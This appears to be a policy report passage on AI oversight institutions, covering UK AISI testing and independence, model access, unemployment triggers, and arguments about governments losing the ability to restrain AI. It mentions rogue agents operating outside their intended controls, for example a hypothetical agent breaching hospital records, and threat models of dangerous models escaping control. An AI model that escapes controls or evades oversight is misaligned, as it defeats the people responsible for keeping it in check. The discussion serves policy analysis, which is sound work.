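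Contracting works badly when nobody inside government can judge the result. If a ministry pays a firm to test a model and the firm reports that the model is safe, the report is of little use unless the ministry's own staff can tell whether the testers tried hard enough to get round the safeguards. The firm may also be lenient because it hopes for work from the developer. A government should therefore employ enough specialists to choose the questions, check the methods and repeat some tests.

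Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry of private AI testers. AISI already publishes Inspect, free testing software that several other national institutes use, and could help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service would then certify the firms. This would add testing capacity that AISI could never employ itself. But AISI would also have a stake in the success of companies whose work it might need to criticise, so leaving certification to another body is sensible.

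### One central unit or many?

The British government has chosen to divide this work among many institutions. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will respond to incidents and monitor AI agents that operate outside their intended controls. Another £70 million will fund a new centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These bodies will work alongside AISI, the AI Economics Institute and the existing National Cyber Security Centre.

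Specialised bodies make sense because the work differs. A team tracing a rogue agent needs secrecy and staff on call at night, while economists need published data and critics. But when several bodies share responsibility, news of an incident may not reach everyone who needs it. If an AI agent broke into a British hospital's records, the developer might report it to AISI, which knows the model. The hospital might call the National Cyber Security Centre, and the new agentic unit would be responsible for the response. If each assumed that another had told ministers, the result could resemble the Medicare case, in which Australia's AI safety body was among the last to hear.

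Merging the institutions into one organisation would be a slow and disruptive solution. A simpler one would be to give developers and victims a single contact point for reports, staffed at all hours, and to name one official who must pass each report on within a day.

The new units will also compete for the same few experts. If the agentic unit hired 20 of AISI's roughly 100 technical staff, the government's best testing team would shrink by about a fifth. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call these staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Shared teams or temporary transfers between the units would reduce the problem.

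### Voluntary or compulsory access?

The weakness of voluntary access became clear in September 2026, when the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A delay that long could matter a great deal, since AISI had only a few days to test one of OpenAI's most capable models before its release in November.

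The following month, the British government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it legal powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refused, according to Smith in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

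Smith objects that ministers introduced the amendment too late for proper scrutiny, and that a country dependent on foreign models shouldn't give developers a reason to stay away. Smith cites GovAI research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The difference of four percentage points is a real but fairly small drawback. It is an upper limit on what the AI Act might have added only if the two markets are otherwise alike, and they aren't, because EU competition and privacy rules also cause delays.

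A more serious difficulty is that legal powers might not have helped in September. The obstacle was a request from the American government, and nothing suggests that the companies had become unwilling. A British law would have forced them to defy one government or the other, and most of them are based in the United States. The UK therefore needs an agreement with the American government as well as a law. The law would help most when a company was reluctant and its own government was indifferent.

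Compulsory access can also damage AISI's relationship with developers. Engineers who explain a model's quirks informally may send only what the law requires once lawyers are involved. Tax inspectors and bank supervisors have handled this for decades by cooperating day to day and keeping their powers in reserve. AISI could work the same way, with developers still helping voluntarily but knowing that it could compel them.

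### Capture

A public body that needs a developer's permission to see its models has a reason not to annoy the developer. Suppose AISI found that a company's safeguards were poor and wanted to publish this a week before the launch. The company could not censor AISI, but it could give the institute less time with the next model, and the institute's managers could anticipate this without being threatened.

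Personal ties add to the risk. Jade Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities, which suggests that its staff are doing the job, but this isn't a strong test of independence because developers usually want to hear about flaws they can fix. A better test would be a case where AISI found something a company wanted to keep quiet.

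Gifts from AI companies are easier to avoid. The new state laboratory for detecting biological threats will receive £100 million from the Treasury and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. If the laboratory builds its systems around the two companies' products, ministers will find it harder to restrict those products later, even though the laboratory does not judge AI models itself. The government could limit this risk by publishing the terms of the gifts, making sure the laboratory can switch to other models, and keeping the laboratory's officials out of decisions about the donors.

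The AI Economics Institute depends on companies for data. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, which sells AI and also signed the statement promising cooperation. The institute could be misled if companies shared data only on uses of AI that went well. It should check their data against tax records and give outside researchers secure access so they can try to reproduce its results.

Ministers can capture an institute too. The AI Economics Institute will publish "selected analysis", so the government could, for example, withhold an estimate just before an election that AI had left 50,000 graduates without a job. Political pressure can also be much cruder, as the dismissal of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner shows.

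The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, is a good model for preventing this. It has a legal right to the government information it needs, and the Treasury can't appoint or dismiss the office's chair without the consent of a committee of MPs. Parliament could give both AI institutes similar protection and require them to publish their main findings on dates fixed in advance. The institutes would still need to keep some details secret, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, but they could report that an AI model had produced them.

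Former officials should also have to declare any shares they own and wait before joining a company whose models they tested. A long ban would put off applicants who are already accepting lower pay. Six months on full salary, with no contact with the company's models, might be a reasonable compromise. For each departing senior official on £145,000 a year, this would cost about £72,500.

### Public budgets and industry spending

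AISI's annual budget is £66 million, or roughly $90 million. Annual American spending on AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, and little more than an hour of that increase would cover AISI's budget for a year.

The comparison is a poor guide to what AISI needs, because testing a model costs much less than building one. Even if AISI had spent its whole current budget on the 30 or more systems it studied in about two years, it would have spent at most £4.4 million on each. Doubling the budget would therefore be cheap, but it might achieve little if AISI couldn't hire enough specialists or get access to the models.

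For the AI Economics Institute, money is a more immediate limit. If an economist costs £120,000 a year including overheads, the £10 million promised by the British government would employ about 83 people for a year, with nothing left for surveys, software or outside research. If the OpenAI Foundation divided its planned $1 billion equally among its four areas, it would spend $250 million in a year on jobs and the economy, nearly twenty times what the government has promised the institute. Researchers who need funding would then have a strong reason to study the questions that interest the foundation.

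Governments could fund monitoring by charging AI developers a fee. Britain's financial regulator already gets its budget from compulsory fees on the firms it supervises. A fee of 0.1% on £50 billion of AI sales would raise £50 million. Unlike a gift of model credits, a fee set by law continues even when the regulator publishes something developers dislike. The money should go through the Treasury or a regulator with a fixed budget, so that officials have no reason to protect the sales of the companies that pay them.

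## When should a warning lead to action?

A well-run institute can give an accurate warning and still change nothing, as American preparations for a pandemic show. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, officials gave out about 85 million N95 respirators (masks that filter out most airborne particles) from the national medical stockpile and never replaced most of them. In 2019 the health department led an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu from China that killed 586,000 Americans. The exercise exposed a lack of money, shortages of supplies and confusion over who was in charge. When the coronavirus arrived a few months later, the stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators that officials thought a severe pandemic would require.

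The officials had the information they needed. But the stockpile's managers had a limited budget and spent much of it on defences against anthrax and smallpox. A politician who paid for masks in 2015 would have had no visible result to show voters. No law required anyone to buy more masks when stocks ran low.

Congress has also failed to respond to high unemployment when the rate was public. After the 2008 financial crisis, it had to vote repeatedly to keep extra unemployment benefits going. Senator Bennet's office (2024) recalls that these benefits lapsed during a political dispute when unemployment was nearly 10%. The longest lapse, in the summer of 2010, was about seven weeks.

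### False alarms and missed warnings

A government can also respond to a threat that never arrives. In February 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of a flu virus that experts feared was like the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no pandemic followed. Officials stopped the programme in December, after some of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis.

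The 1976 vaccinations were a response to a false alarm, and the empty stockpile of 2020 resulted from a missed warning. A government that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer real threats but respond to more false ones. Better data can reduce both errors but not eliminate them.

The cheaper a measure is compared with the harm it would prevent, the less sure a government needs to be before taking it.

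Splitting a decision into stages also helps. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme for the US government, criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. Officials could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread.

### Automatic triggers

With an automatic trigger, legislators make the decision before the emergency, so the response can start without another vote.

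In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a trigger for the American government to start sending money to households. The Sahm rule compares the average unemployment rate over the last three months with the lowest three-month average in the previous twelve months. A rise of at least half a percentage point suggests that a recession has begun. The rule would have picked up every American recession since 1970 in its early months. But it gave a false alarm in July 2024, when the average had risen from 3.6% to just over 4.1%, partly because people had joined the labour force.

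In October 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed a bill with triggers of this kind to prepare for job losses from AI. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026). The bill builds on an earlier one (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (Senator Bennet's office, 2025) describes the steps in the earlier bill.

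| Average unemployment over three months | Extra weeks of benefits |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 |
| 6.5% | 26 |
| 7.5% | 39 |
| 8.5% | 52 |

In the 2025 version, these weeks came on top of at least 26 weeks of regular benefits. The first 13 extra weeks would also start after a half-point rise in national unemployment, measured as in the Sahm rule. This trigger would have mistakenly started them in July 2024, but at little cost, because only people who had used up their regular benefits and still had no job could have claimed them.

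The two kinds of trigger complement each other. If unemployment rose from 4% by 0.4 points a year, it would never set off the half-point rule, but it would reach 5.5% after nearly four years. The highest step, 8.5%, is more of a last resort, since reaching it from 4% would require about 7.7 million more Americans to be out of work.

These triggers work whatever caused the job losses, but Wyden's bill also includes a Transition Wages programme for workers displaced by technology, which would have to establish why each applicant lost their job. The bill would also give an allowance to jobseekers without regular benefits. In the 2025 version, this was $250 a week and covered people looking for their first job, the group that AI seems to have affected most.

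Blake considered the bill unlikely to pass because Democrats were in the minority. Its sponsors had proposed a similar reform in 2023, when they warned that the country was as unprepared for a major crisis as it had been before the pandemic (Senate Finance Committee, 2023).

### What a national trigger misses

Suppose unemployment doubles from 4% to 8% in occupations that employ 5% of workers, and doesn't change elsewhere. The national rate rises by 5% of four points, or 0.2 points. In the United States, about 340,000 more people would be out of work, but neither the half-point rule nor the 5.5% level would trigger any extra benefits. Unemployment in these occupations would have to reach 14% to trigger the half-point rule alone.

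A trigger based on these occupations would catch the change easily. Suppose a monthly survey, roughly the size of the American household survey, reaches 50,000 people who have or want a job. About 2,500 of them would be in the affected occupations. When the true rate is 4%, the survey's figure would usually fall between 3.2% and 4.8% by chance, so a jump to 8% would be obvious within a month.

But nobody knows in advance which occupations to watch. If the government divided the workforce into 500 occupations of equal size, the survey would reach only 100 people in each. An alarm that went off when at least eight of the 100 were unemployed would detect a real doubling of unemployment, from 4% to 8%, only slightly more than half the time. Even if the true rate were 4% in every occupation, about 24 occupations would set off the alarm each month by chance.

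Averaging three months of data would cut false alarms to about one every two months if each month's sample were separate, but it would delay the warning. The improvement would be smaller in practice because the American survey interviews the same households for several months in a row.

Regional triggers have a similar problem. In a state where the affected occupations employ 15% of workers, doubling their unemployment would raise the state's rate by 0.6 percentage points, enough to meet a half-point trigger. But if the state had 2% of the country's workers, the survey would reach only about 1,000 people there, and chance could easily move the monthly rate by that much. Weekly counts of people claiming unemployment benefits avoid this sampling error, but they leave out graduates who have never had a job.

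Occupational and regional alarms are therefore better for starting an investigation than for releasing money. Officials could check each alarm against payroll records and job adverts. If this check wrongly confirmed one in ten false alarms, the 24 false alarms a month would fall to two or three. People looking for their first job have no previous occupation, so the government would need a separate trigger for them, perhaps based on junior vacancies.

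A law with triggers should also say what happens if a figure is missing, as the American unemployment rate was for October 2025.

### Graduated responses

Governments can match the strength of their response to the strength of the evidence. The table starts with the mildest measures.

| Response | Evidence that would justify it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Closer measurement | One unusual figure | A few weeks of analysts' time or an extra survey |
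| Preparation, such as new benefit software or agreements with colleges | A plausible scenario | Small, because the work also helps in an ordinary recession |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Rising unemployment from any cause | Payments to people who are out of work anyway |
| Retraining for particular occupations | Several months of losses, confirmed by a second source | Courses that lead nowhere |
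| Limits on how firms use AI | Documented harm from that use | Lost benefits until the rule is lifted |
| Limits on developing advanced AI | Tests or incidents that reveal a danger nobody can otherwise contain | Potentially enormous |

Governments shouldn't wait for proof that AI is causing disruption before taking the first two measures. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's wages. Replacing such systems takes years, so a government has to start before it knows whether it will need the new ones.

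Legislators should also pass the rules for longer benefits now, with payments to start when the triggers are met. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* similarly calls for reducing the harm of losing a job "for any reason". But benefits would not be enough if AI permanently removed whole types of work. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) argues that sweeping job losses would need other policies.

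In December 2026, an American task force included the need for triggers among its main findings. The chipmaker NVIDIA ran the task force with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt. SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* recommends setting measurable thresholds in advance and scaling support to the level of need. It reports no mass unemployment from AI so far, but calls for its 19 recommendations to be designed or put in place soon, ideally in the next 12 to 24 months. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) notes that the recommendations have no confirmed government funding.

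NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome because several recommendations, such as subsidised AI accounts for students and small businesses, would increase demand for AI and therefore for NVIDIA's chips. The recommendations cover data, access to AI, education, help for workers and shared prosperity, but not limits on AI. The advice on triggers is more credible because NVIDIA doesn't obviously gain much from it.

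The 12-to-24-month window is a judgement about urgency, not a forecast of when disruption will come. It is also short compared with the time needed to produce new statistics. If Congress passed a law like the AWARE Act in June 2027 and the Bureau of Labor Statistics took the full 18 months to start collecting data, the window would close before collection began. The first triggers will therefore have to use existing statistics.

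### Could governments lose the ability to limit AI?

Governments may be unable to limit AI later if they wait. Unemployment benefits can still be paid after a delay, though people will suffer in the meantime. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI before they decide they need to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of more advanced AI.

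Barnett considers an international agreement that bans training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. To enforce it, governments would gather most AI chips into data centres they can monitor. This is feasible now because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, and most chips are in relatively few large data centres.

A dangerous model would be much harder to control after training. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model may take only a few. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company could delete the model, but other countries could not be certain that it had deleted every copy.

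The paper lists 15 ways governments could lose control and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse, including the training or release of a dangerous model and continued progress in algorithms. Nobody knows where the point of no return is for any of the 15, so a government can't set a trigger just before it. Barnett therefore recommends acting early with measures that cost relatively little, such as tracking chips, requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, and starting talks between the United States and China.

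The argument is convincing about models that anyone can copy, but chip tracking may gain less time than it seems to. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would then need only 100 after about 20 months at the fastest rate, or just over six years at the slowest. Barnett accepts that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably also require restricting research, which would be far more intrusive.

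Some of the recommendations also have drawbacks. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power from large companies instead. That would make chips easier to track, but it would also give those companies more power over everyone else.

### Does acting early lock in bad policy?

Critics of early action argue that a rule based on weak evidence can outlast its usefulness because firms spend money complying with it, officials build careers on enforcing it, and companies that benefit from it lobby to keep it. Some of the most advanced models no longer reach California's threshold for training compute, an example of how quickly a rule can become outdated. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) recommends targeted, adaptable policies rather than sweeping intervention.

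This objection is strongest against rules that name a particular technology, number or occupation. Legislators can reduce the risk by giving such rules an expiry date and letting a regulator update the numbers. The objection is weaker against longer unemployment benefits, which stop when unemployment falls, and against reporting duties, which a government can repeal with little loss.

The harm from delay can also be hard to undo, for example if a developer releases a dangerous open-weight model. For limits on AI itself, governments should therefore prepare a measure before deciding whether to use it, which American officials failed to do in 1976. They could track large stocks of chips and require incident reports now, but wait to restrict sales and research until tests or incidents provide stronger evidence.

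They could also agree on an automatic, temporary delay. If official testers found that a model could carry out a serious attack that existing defences couldn't stop, the developer would have to wait 60 days before releasing it, while defenders prepared. A false alarm would cost the developer two months of sales, and the delay would end after 60 days unless the government produced evidence for extending it. The same delay should apply to using the model inside the company.
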